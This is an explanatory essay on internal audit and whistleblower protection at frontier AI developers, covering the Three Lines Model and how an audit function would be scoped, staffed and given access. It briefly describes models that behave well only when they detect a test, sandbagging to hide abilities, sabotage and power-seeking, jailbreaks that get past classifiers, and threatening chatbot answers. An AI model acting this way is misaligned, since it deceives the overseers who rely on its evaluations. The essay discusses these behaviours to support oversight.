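# Internal audit and whistleblower protection at AI developers

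## What internal audit and whistleblowing are, and the problem they address

Internal audit and whistleblowing are two ways for information about danger or wrongdoing inside a company to get past the managers in charge. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works and reports its findings to the board of directors. Whistleblowing is the reporting of danger or wrongdoing by someone who learned of it on the inside, usually an employee. Internal audit as a discipline dates to the 1930s, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), and is now standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies. In 1989, the United States passed its Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers many federal employees. The idea of applying either practice to frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models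 at or near the highest level of capability, is more recent.

### Who knows what about risk

A board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive members work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes this as a principal-agent problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). In economics, this is a problem that arises when a principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about it and has different interests. Both conditions are necessary because an agent with the same interests would report bad news unprompted, and a principal who could see everything would not need to ask. Here the board is the principal, the executives are the agents, and the task is to keep risk at an acceptable level.

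The information that reaches a developer's board can understate risks even if nobody lies. The people who train a model often test it too, and they have strong reasons to want it released soon, so they may play down a worrying result without realizing it. Several developers have also promised, in their safety frameworks (published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards), to pause if their safeguards fall short. A pause would cost a great deal, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Results can also change as they are passed up to the board, so that one an engineer called inconclusive is described as reassuring two summaries later.

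The best-known example comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of the directors then had to resign after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. The press reported that board members felt Altman had withheld important information from them and had even lied. Schuett treats those reports with caution and does not claim that an internal audit function would have changed the outcome, but the episode shows how much can depend on whether a board trusts what its executives tell it.

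Regulators and the public are even further removed. A regulator did not hire the managers, so it is not a principal in the strict sense, but it has the same difficulty, with one more layer of people in between. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what the developers chose or were required to disclose. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

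### Internal audit as a corporate function

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's international standards, defines internal auditing as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates governance, risk management and controls. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines assurance as a statement meant to raise confidence in those processes by comparing them with established criteria. Gomez and colleagues add that evidence must support the statement.

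An audit finding is a gap between what the criteria require and what the auditors observe, so an audit without criteria can't produce findings. At a frontier AI developer, the obvious source of criteria is the safety framework. If the framework requires certain tests before release, auditors can establish whether the tests took place, on which version of the model, and whether anyone with the power to delay the release read the results.

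The IIA also distinguishes objectivity from independence. Objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased attitude. Independence means that nothing in the internal audit function's position prevents it from doing its work without bias. Companies try to secure independence by having the head of the function, the chief audit executive, report directly to the board, typically to an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors.

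Outside corporate governance, people use "internal audit" more loosely. Raji and colleagues (2020), whose usage Schuett contrasts with his own, call an audit internal whenever the auditor belongs to the organisation being audited. A research team that checks its own company's model for bias would qualify. So would Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose task is to show ways the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. Such a team may do excellent and quite adversarial work, but to count as internal audit in the corporate sense it would also need a line to the board that bypasses management and a remit covering the company's risk management as a whole.

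In an external audit, the auditor comes from another organisation, as when METR, a non-profit research group, tests a developer's model for dangerous capabilities. (Under a definition based on whether the auditor has a contract with the company, METR would count as internal.) External auditors are more independent of the company than its own staff can be. However, they may lack context, the company may hesitate to show them unreleased research, and their reports usually describe a single moment. Schuett (2022) therefore argues in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that developers should have both internal and external audits. External checks have so far been limited in scope. Gomez and colleagues found evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards, along with security certifications, but little evidence of external assurance about how developers govern themselves or whether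 they follow their own safety frameworks.

### The Three Lines Model

Companies commonly describe the place of internal audit with the Three Lines Model, which divides risk work among those who run operations, those who support and challenge them, and internal audit. The model's origins are unclear, but Schuett finds a similar approach in a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the first explicit mentions in 2003. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors began to recommend it to banks. The IIA published a version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", revised it in 2020, and replaced it on 8 July 2026 with a statement written mainly for boards, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. The latest revision kept the core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines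 Model*.

At an AI developer, the first line consists of the researchers, engineers and product managers who build and deploy models. They are responsible for identifying and estimating the risks of what they build, and for reducing those risks by training the models further or limiting who gets access. In Schuett's proposal, responsibility runs from the research lead on a single project, through middle managers, to the chief technology officer or chief scientist.

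The second line supports and challenges the first. It includes the risk management team, led by a chief risk officer, and usually the legal and compliance team. A lawyer who writes an opinion on whether a release is lawful is in the second line, but a legal department that is itself responsible for ensuring compliance is in the first. Schuett observed in 2022 that safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management. He advised companies against giving these teams a second-line role, even though they seem suited to it.

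Internal audit is the third line and assesses the work of the first two. IIA-Australia (2026) shows the first two lines inside the line management structure and internal audit outside it. Audit firms, third-party evaluators and supervisory authorities are outside the company.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The team that trains the model tests it and records a score. The risk team asks whether the score falls below the threshold in the safety framework, and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Internal auditors ask whether the risk team did its review before the decision to release the model, whether that review could have blocked the release, and whether this kind of test can support any conclusion about weapons.

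The board would then hear about the model from two people. The chief risk officer reports the level of risk and what the company has done about it, for example that the model is below the threshold and the safeguards are in place. The chief audit executive reports how far the board can rely on that information. Schuett's example is a finding that the company's method for evaluating risks is flawed. Such a finding does not give the board a second estimate of the risk. The model's score may be accurate even if the test is too weak for the board to learn what it wants to know.

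Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. Spreading responsibility over several groups can leave nobody feeling responsible. Risk staff who work closely with profit-seeking colleagues can adopt their appetite for risk, or may lack the expertise to challenge them. And the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. I think this last criticism is the most serious, because it repeats the board's own problem at a lower level. Schuett does not regard the criticisms as fatal, but he found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk.

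### Whistleblowing and what it is confused with

If the first line has left something out, the person who knows probably works there. That person becomes a whistleblower by reporting it to someone able to act on it. The obvious deterrent is retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, and any other harm that an employer inflicts because someone made a report. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, illegal activity or other wrongdoing in an organisation.

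A whistleblower can report a concern inside the company, to an authority, or to the public. Inside the company, the report may go to a manager, to the board, or through an internal reporting channel, which is a procedure for staff to raise concerns by name or anonymously. Outside authorities include the market surveillance authorities, to which people can complain under the European Union's AI Act. Reports to the public usually go through a journalist. The further a report goes outside the company, the less power management has to suppress it and the less control the whistleblower has over where the information ends up. Losing that control matters more than usual at an AI developer, because an account of exactly how a model helps with weapons work could itself do harm.

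A protected disclosure is a report for which the law or a company's policy forbids punishment. Not every whistleblower's report qualifies. Protection tends to depend on the subject of the report and on whether the person followed the prescribed procedure. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections cover only breaches of law, and that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

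Leaking overlaps with whistleblowing. A leaker shares confidential material without permission, for any motive, and the material may reveal no wrongdoing (a launch date, for example). An engineer who sends a reporter proof that the company suppressed a test result is both leaking and blowing the whistle.

Employees can dissent openly without revealing anything new. A researcher who tells a company meeting that a planned release is premature disputes a judgement about facts the audience already knows. Employees can also dissent in public. In 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies and other researchers signed an open letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter argued for a general policy rather than reporting a particular event.

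When someone resigns in protest, outsiders learn that a well-placed person found something intolerable, but they may never learn what. If the person goes on to describe what happened, that is whistleblowing, which is a separate act from resigning. After resigning, the person can also no longer see what the company does next.

### Planned search and volunteered reports

Internal auditors look for problems according to a plan. The chief audit executive writes the plan, which ranks the company's activities by risk and lists what the team will examine in the coming period. The board approves it, and a mandate gives the auditors authority to carry it out. A whistleblower has no plan or mandate and reports what they happened to come across in their job.

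Internal audit and whistleblowing fail in different ways. An audit can miss a problem because the plan left out the relevant activity, because the auditors could not get the records or did not understand them, or because someone toned down the finding before it reached the board. Auditing is also harder when the technology is new. A whistleblower report is never made if nobody saw the problem, if those who saw it did not recognise it, or if they did not speak up for fear of losing their jobs.

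Internal audit and whistleblowing also differ in timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so auditors who review release decisions once a year would be about three releases behind. An engineer whose test is cancelled knows the same day. But the engineer may not know that another team ran the test a week earlier, which auditors with access to both teams' records can check.

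An audit that finds no problems is also more informative than a reporting channel that receives no complaints. If auditors compare ten release decisions with the safety framework and find no gap, the board has evidence that those ten decisions followed it. The board learns very little from an absence of employee complaints, because all may be well, or employees may be afraid or may never have heard of the reporting channel.

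Each mechanism can make up for some of what the other lacks. Auditors can use a report to decide where to look, and the IIA expects them to adjust their audit plan as circumstances change. They can also protect the whistleblower, for instance by requesting the records of ten releases when they suspect a problem with only one. In turn, auditors interview staff, and someone who would never file a complaint may well answer a direct question. They can examine the reporting channel as they would any other control, checking how long the company takes to answer reports, what it did about them, and whether the people who made them still work there.

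Internal audit could also receive whistleblowers' reports itself. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board, and sensitive details would stay within the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for auditors. Some internal audit functions already help manage whistleblowing arrangements, though, and IIA UK warns boards to watch for conflicts of interest where they do. A team that runs the channel cannot give independent assurance that it works, so the board would need someone else to check it.

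All of these arrangements take problems no further than the board, so they are of little use if the directors would rather not know. Internal audit can fail even before a problem reaches the board, if the auditors are no longer independent of the managers they are meant to check. An employee who sees either of these happen can only tell the authorities or the public.

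## The theoretical case for an internal audit function

Schuett's 2023 preprint, later published in *Risk Analysis*, makes the most detailed argument that frontier AI developers should have an internal audit function. It contains no measurements because no frontier developer seemed to have such a function when he wrote it.

He argues that frontier models could do serious harm and that developers' methods for assessing that harm are immature, so some of the methods will be flawed. He adds that nobody at these companies has the job of looking for the flaws. Internal auditors do that job in other industries, and they report to a board that can overrule management. He concludes that developers should have internal auditors too, even though auditors slow things down and sometimes fail.

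### Five governance problems

Schuett starts from five problems. One, which he calls the unexpected capabilities problem, is that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody knows about. Overall performance improves smoothly as a developer adds data and computing power, but a particular ability can appear abruptly, and nobody can test for every ability that might matter. Users can also add abilities by training the model further or connecting it to other software. Schuett notes that some researchers dispute that abilities appear abruptly, but his argument depends only on tests missing some abilities.

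The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find ways around the safeguards, and further training can remove them. Some harmful uses also look like harmless ones. For example, a model that writes good business emails can also write good phishing emails. The proliferation problem is that models spread. Other groups reproduce popular models within a year or two, thieves may steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and some developers publish their models' weights, which they cannot take back.

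Auditors cannot make a model controllable or recall its weights, but these problems matter to the argument because they make it worse to find a flaw late. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after publishing the weights can do very little about it.

The risk assessment problem bears more directly on auditing. Developers have no historical data on harms that have never happened, so they rely on forecasts. Schuett considers their methods much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries, and infers that some of the developers' practices will be unfit for purpose. That is a fair inference about any young field, but it doesn't establish how many practices are flawed or how badly.

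AI developers mostly did not follow established practice in risk governance. Schuett found no sign of a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or the Three Lines Model. OpenAI's Preparedness team handled only catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. He relied on public information and acknowledged that developers might have such structures under other names.

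This last premise needs some correction. Schuett himself observed in his 2022 paper that the big technology companies, including Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, all seemed to have internal audit functions. Their auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. A company can fix that by giving its existing auditors a new task, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to create a team.

Some of Schuett's details are also out of date. He wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit parent owned all returns above a threshold, but the company ended that arrangement when it restructured in October 2025. He thought the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI might include rules on internal audit. The Code now exists, and Gomez and colleagues argue that an internal audit function can help a company assess large-scale risks as the Code calls for. They also address how to set up such a function,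 a question Schuett left open. His central observation has held up better, since Gomez and colleagues still described practical experience of internal audit at frontier developers as something to come in December 2025.

### Where a developer's evaluations can mislead

Developers rely heavily on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Schuett gives four reasons the results may be inaccurate or unreliable, and suggests what auditors could do about each.

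A developer may never have tested for a particular danger. Auditors could examine how the company decides which tests to run, and ask through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what other developers test for. Comparing the company's tests with those of other developers takes little technical knowledge, but it will not expose a danger that the whole industry has overlooked.

A laboratory result may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. Schuett proposes that auditors use an initial set of results to predict later ones. Suppose a model fails ten simple hacking tasks and the auditors predict that it will fail harder ones. If it then passes several, the company learns to put less weight on the first ten results. But this exercise tests only how well one laboratory result predicts another. Records of misuse after release would be more direct evidence of how the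 model behaves in ordinary use.

Auditors could also counter the bias of people who test what they have built, by attending discussions of test results and challenging convenient interpretations. Schuett has tests during training in mind. This bias is more of a worry at that stage, when staff decide whether an odd result deserves a closer look. Before release, a separate team may test the model with prompts its developers have not seen, and some companies bring in outsiders. However, auditors who join discussions of test results during training every week may come to share responsibility for the conclusions and end up auditing themselves.

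Schuett's remaining reason is that most evaluations show what a model does but not why. A model capable of deception could behave well only when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough expertise could test for deception themselves, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team might. This is his most ambitious proposal and the least like auditing. If the auditors also judge the model by its behaviour, they face the same difficulty as the original testers. More realistically, they could ask whether the company has considered sandbagging and what evidence led it to rule that out.

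Security suits auditors better because it has published standards. Schuett cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which suggests that frontier developers cannot defend themselves against the most capable attackers. Auditors could hire outside specialists to attack the company's systems and look for weaknesses. Auditors could also check the company's practices against standards such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the US standards agency NIST.

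Auditors could also find out whether a company follows its safety framework in practice. Schuett worries that staff might treat the required steps as a formality to avoid a costly pause, so he wants auditors to attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents. Meeting records may show that a required safety review took place on the right day, for example, but an employee may tell auditors that it lasted ten minutes and that the company had already booked the launch event.

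### A second report to the board

Schuett thinks an independent check on executives' reports matters especially at frontier developers, because their safety frameworks give the board decisions to make. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the board to overrule senior management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes to the framework. A director voting on such a change would want someone other than the executives proposing it to assess how well the current version has worked.

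The auditors' report can also improve the executives' report. Executives who expect auditors to examine the evidence have less to gain by slanting it, even in years when the auditors find no problems.

Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which sets in when compliance staff, internal auditors and outside firms all report separately to the board. Directors can read every report and still believe that the safety framework works, without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. He recommends that everyone who provides assurance use the same terms and risk thresholds, share information, and submit joint reports where appropriate. Joint reports may, however, leave out disagreements that the board needs to hear about.

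### A contact point for whistleblowers

Schuett's third use for internal audit is to receive reports from whistleblowers. He points out that insiders keep quiet out of loyalty as well as fear. Reporting to a colleague may feel less like a betrayal than calling a regulator, and the company can deal with the concern while the model is still in development. The auditors could also advise the whistleblower on further steps.

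Internal audit is independent of management, while a human resources or legal department usually answers to the same executives as the manager a whistleblower's report is about. Schuett claims that internal audit would be more trustworthy than other parts of the company, and that seems right.

An internal audit function may still not be trustworthy enough. Auditors can tell the board that a manager has dismissed a whistleblower, but they cannot reverse the dismissal. In a team of six, the details of a complaint may identify the person who made it, however discreet the auditors are. If the complaint is about the chief executive, the head of internal audit has to confront someone with a lot of informal influence over the audit team. If it is about the board, internal audit has no higher authority within the company to report to.

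### The limits Schuett accepts

Schuett concedes that researchers and executives may find internal auditors annoying and bureaucratic, or oppose them outright for fear of what the auditors might find. Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett commends this, but thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods. The board might then have investigated and had the assessment repeated, which would have added weeks or months.

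Schuett argues that such a delay could be in the developer's own interest. Alphabet's share price fell by 9%, or $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, and Microsoft got bad press when Bing Chat gave users bizarre and sometimes threatening answers. These examples show that embarrassing products cost money, but they are weaker evidence that companies will tolerate auditors of catastrophic risk, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A two-month delay would also take up more than half of the estimated 110 days between major releases. Schuett does not think society should rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

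He also warns of capture, in which senior managers informally influence an internal audit function that is independent on paper. He describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every such function. He proposes adding outsiders, including external auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) and ethics boards. This helps only if management does not choose those outsiders and decide what they see.

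Capture is a more serious objection than friction. Friction causes delay, but a captured audit function could be worse than none, because directors who trust it will ask fewer questions of their own. In a footnote, Schuett mentions a worry from the literature on external audit that an organisation may care more about being seen to undergo an audit than about the audit's substance. Yet he also tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit function would get most of the publicity benefits. A company that set one up for publicity would have little reason to give the auditors real power.

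The last limitation he identifies is that internal audit depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find flaws. Internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Companies can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and he suggests a mix. AI tools could help, but auditors without AI expertise would need some way to check the tools' output.

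Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. He does not estimate the size of either, so readers who expect more capture than he does can reasonably disagree.

### Auditing without a settled standard

Audit findings depend on criteria, and Schuett acknowledges that nobody has settled the criteria for much of frontier AI safety. He takes six success factors from a 2008 study of IT audits by Merhout and Havelka and considers how each would apply at an AI developer. IT auditors need an established method, but none exists for frontier AI, and any new one might soon be out of date. They also need enough time, but developers have strong reasons to hurry. They need prompt and honest answers, which are harder to get at some developers because the product and safety teams do not get on well.

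How much this damages his case depends on what the auditors are judging. They can establish whether a company followed its own rules without any consensus on AI safety. They can also judge much of the decision process, such as whether the person who approved a release had a bonus that depended on it, or whether the test results arrived before the decision. Whether the safeguards are good enough is much harder to judge. Without an agreed standard, the auditors' answer is one more expert opinion, and the researchers they are auditing may well know more.

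Schuett wants auditors to assess both whether the company complies with its framework and whether its risk management is adequate. His argument is convincing for compliance and process but much weaker for adequacy. Auditing against the company's own framework does not establish adequacy, because a company that promises very little will pass easily. Auditors can at least report that a rule is too vague to test, which would be useful for a board to know before it approves the next version of the framework.

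### Criticism of the Three Lines Model

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the Three Lines Model said their organisation followed it. Much of the criticism of the model comes from banking, where it has been in use longest. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*). The commission found that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people doing the business.

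The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report *Changing banking for good* (2013) recommended that banks assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Schuett's design partly meets this recommendation. He makes the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk management process and advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for risk between executives.

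*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes failures in each of the three lines. At the Swiss bank UBS, the business units built up large positions in American mortgage securities, and top management received only general reports that understated the exposure. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Second-line staff questioned him several times, but he gave false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough.

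UBS's internal auditors reviewed the trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but they took months to finalise the report, a delay that Arndorfer and Minto call critical. This case is the most troubling for Schuett's argument because the auditors examined the right desk and found a real problem. A frontier developer might release another model in the time they took to finish the report.

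Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of external auditors and supervisors, who would exchange information with the internal auditors. Following other scholars, Schuett replies that extra lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. The proposal also assumes a supervisor with access like that of bank supervisors.

Other critics focus on the boundary between the first two lines. Some interviewees in Enterprise Risk (2020), a trade magazine, said that first-line staff did not think of themselves as a first line, and that risk staff struggled to stay independent partly because they knew less than the people they were checking. That gap in knowledge could be very wide at an AI developer, where the first line is inventing the technology. Schuett also discusses a complaint about bureaucracy and cost from *The practice of risk oversight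 since the global financial crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015), a thesis based on 61 interviews and 17 weeks inside London financial institutions.

The model's defenders mostly blame the companies that use it. *Whose line is it anyway?*, written by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, says that firms adopt the model half-heartedly and get correspondingly poor results. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors concedes in *The three lines of defence* that the model is no "silver bullet" and that much depends on the audit team's standing, scope and resources. The IIA's 2020 revision made the model less prescriptive, according to PKF's *Three lines model no longer a defence*. Dash (2025), a former executive director of India's central bank, describes the change as a move from structures to roles.

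Poor implementation may well explain many of the failures, but defenders of the three lines of defence model can use it to excuse any failure unless they say beforehand what good implementation would look like. If most banks implement the model badly, an AI company trying it for the first time should not expect to do better. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the model's effectiveness "untested". Schuett agrees, treating past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it, but he notes that there are some studies of internal audit by itself.

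His case for internal audit does not depend on the whole model, since a company could have auditors who report to the board without dividing its other staff into lines. But auditors work largely from other people's records, so a weak risk team leaves them with less information to work with.

### Whether the board will act

An internal audit prevents harm from a flaw only if the auditors examine the right activity, recognise the flaw, report it without softening it, and finish before the release, and the board then acts. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the board would act in time on about a third of the flaws. The 80% figure is invented, and real steps would not be independent, since pressure to release a model can rush the audit, soften the report and make directors reluctant to act, all at the same time.

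Schuett writes mostly about the steps before the board's decision. He lists actions a board can take, such as replacing the chief executive or blocking a partnership, but directors may be unwilling to take them. They may share management's view that a delay would hand the market to a competitor. They may also be deterred by what happened to the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. A written finding at least makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

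The case for internal audit is therefore strongest at a company with a specific safety framework, auditors who can see the relevant records in time, and directors prepared to delay a release. Such a company probably has fewer flaws to find. A company whose managers resent scrutiny and whose board defers to them probably has more flaws and is less likely to act on what auditors find. Schuett's answer is eventual regulation, which may include requiring companies to have an internal audit function. That requirement would deal with companies that refuse to appoint auditors, but directors could still ignore the auditors' findings.

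## How an internal audit function would be built and run

A frontier AI developer setting up an internal audit function must decide what the auditors will examine, who they will be, how often they will audit and how much they may see. Gomez and colleagues compare the options for each decision. They rate the options on cost, friction and independence, using their own judgement informed by auditing standards and practice in other industries.

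### What the auditors examine

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions about it. An audit of the model might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, or whether classifiers (filters that block harmful requests and answers) withstand attempts to get past them. This kind of audit gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it is also the most expensive, because it takes scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its findings go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Even a perfect classifier can't prevent misuse by someone who has stolen the model's weights, because they can run the model without it.

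An audit of the systems around a model covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use established methods from IT and security auditing, and their conclusions stay valid longer than those of a model audit because companies change their infrastructure less often than their models. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors verify cryptographically that the model customers use is the version that went through safety testing. If it isn't, the safety results may not apply to the product. A systems audit can't measure the danger those systems have to contain, though. It can establish that staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

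Governance audits examine who may approve a release, what the board knew, and whether anyone overrode an objection. They stay valid longest and are the cheapest kind, since they rely mainly on interviews and documents. Auditors might look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern, or for occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If they find no such occasions, they have to work out why. Perhaps no model came near a threshold, or staff treat the framework as a formality.

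A company can also have good paperwork and bad security. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

Combining all three levels lets auditors trace a single claim from the board's decision to the test behind it. If the minutes show that directors approved a release because the classifiers worked, the auditors can check which test the directors had in mind, whether it used the released model, and whether they can reproduce the result. This is a better reason to combine levels than the one Gomez and colleagues give. They rate the combination as the most durable because controls at one level can compensate when assurance at another goes out of date. That seems optimistic, because a new jailbreak makes last quarter's classifier test obsolete even if the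 board minutes are sound.

### Who does the auditing

An in-house team's members are employees who know how the company works in practice, can follow a problem for years, and can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company. However, outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Frontier developers can recruit technical talent fairly easily, but they would have to learn how to run an audit.

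At the other extreme, the company hires an outside firm to do almost everything. The firm has a tested method and can compare the company with its other clients. But it knows less about the company's technology and culture, so it may find it harder to tell whether a control works in practice. It may also sell consultancy to the same company. Outsourcing also requires the company to share the most information with outsiders, which may be unacceptable if that information includes model weights.

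In a co-sourced arrangement, an internal chief audit executive stays in charge of the audit plan and reports and brings in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think this gives a frontier developer the most flexibility. The chief audit executive could hire biosecurity experts for one audit and penetration testers for the next, while keeping the most sensitive evidence inside the company. The arrangement requires more coordination, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a finding.

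Keeping evidence inside the company also limits what the specialists can conclude. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. METR could judge where the evidence was strong or weak, but it did not inspect most of the sensitive material behind the answers. An outside review is less independent if insiders select everything the reviewer reads.

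A company that outsources internal audit can bring the work in-house later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, in which its own staff and an outside firm shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A young AI company could do the same if its contract requires the outside firm to hand over its working papers.

### How often the auditors return

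Companies decide separately how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each activity in it. Revising the plan takes little beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a quarterly review. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with regular updates the minimum for a frontier developer.

Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks illustrate why auditors need to update their plan as risks change. In August 2025 the company described attackers who used its model but still directed the operations themselves. Three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. The risk ranking in an audit plan written that summer could easily have been too low by autumn.

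In most industries, auditors review high-risk activities every year, moderate risks every one to two years, and low risks every two to three. Annual audits suit governance, but a model may be obsolete before its next audit. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but the additional interviews and document requests would take safety staff away from work the company needs. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the fastest-changing risks and for the period after a serious incident.

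Auditors can also carry out unscheduled reviews when something goes wrong. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half of the 110 days between major releases. That is fast for an audit, but too slow if a company needs the findings before a launch the following week.

Continuous auditing, in which software collects and checks evidence all the time, avoids much of this delay. It works well for questions a computer can settle, such as whether everyone with access to the weights has current authorisation. It requires expensive infrastructure, and someone has to audit the software too.

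*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes practices for outside auditors that would also suit internal ones. Auditors would time each check according to its subject, reviewing governance and culture once or twice a year, carrying out a review at each release, major training run or serious incident, and using automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day. Each conclusion would hold only under stated conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when the company changed them. Directors could then tell whether an audit still covers the current model.

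Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Testing more often therefore does not solve everything, because repeating a weak test only gives a board more weak results.

### What the auditors may see

Internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to a company's records, systems and people. At a frontier developer this access is a security risk, because anyone who can copy the weights can leak them. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide information into four categories.

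Structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and policies, is the least sensitive, and the authors see little reason to withhold any of it. Procedural information describes how the company carries out its policies, for example the written method for a dangerous-capability test. METR once reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain an open-weight model to make it dangerous, and made recommendations without handling the model. But an attacker could use such a document to find a way around the safeguards.

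Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and internal messages, and shows what people actually do. Without it, auditors can confirm that a sensible procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Technical information, which includes weights, system logs and raw test results, is the most sensitive category. Auditors can't judge a model's safeguards without at least some of it.

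If these limits leave the auditors with too little evidence for "reasonable assurance", a fairly confident conclusion, they can offer only "limited assurance" and should explain what they could not examine. A chief audit executive who signs a confident opinion after management has refused access to the logs is misleading the board.

Under a tiered system, generalist auditors read policies and board papers on ordinary company computers, while a few technical auditors examine weights and security incidents in a clean room. The clean room is a computing environment with no outside network connection. Its software disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and records everything the auditor does. To examine the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, the auditor has to be in a secure room at headquarters. A company can also limit how long auditors have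 access and how many queries they make. OpenAI set such limits in 2025 when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read the private reasoning of two of its models.

Such precautions can work against the audit. If the security team runs the clean room and reads its activity logs, it can see which incidents an auditor examining the team finds suspicious. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments in which the company under audit can neither watch nor influence the tests. An internal audit function could partly achieve this by giving the logs to someone outside the team under audit and having the board's audit committee settle disputes over access. Better technology may also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

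### One audit from start to finish

Gomez and colleagues provide sample documents for an audit cycle, with invented figures. The cycle begins with a risk register, in which the auditors list what could go wrong and score each risk by its likelihood and impact. In the sample, a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model scores 15 and is rising. A capability test that misses a dangerous ability scores 10, and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. These scores help rank the risks, but the difference between 8 and 10 means little for events that have never happened.

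The auditors then trace how the cyberattack could happen and where the company could stop it. For the attack to succeed, the model would have to be capable of it, the company would have to release the model, the classifiers would have to let the attacker's requests through, and the monitoring team would have to miss them or respond too late. Each point where the company could stop the attack is a possible audit subject. The chief audit executive proposes which to examine, and the board or one of its committees approves the plan.

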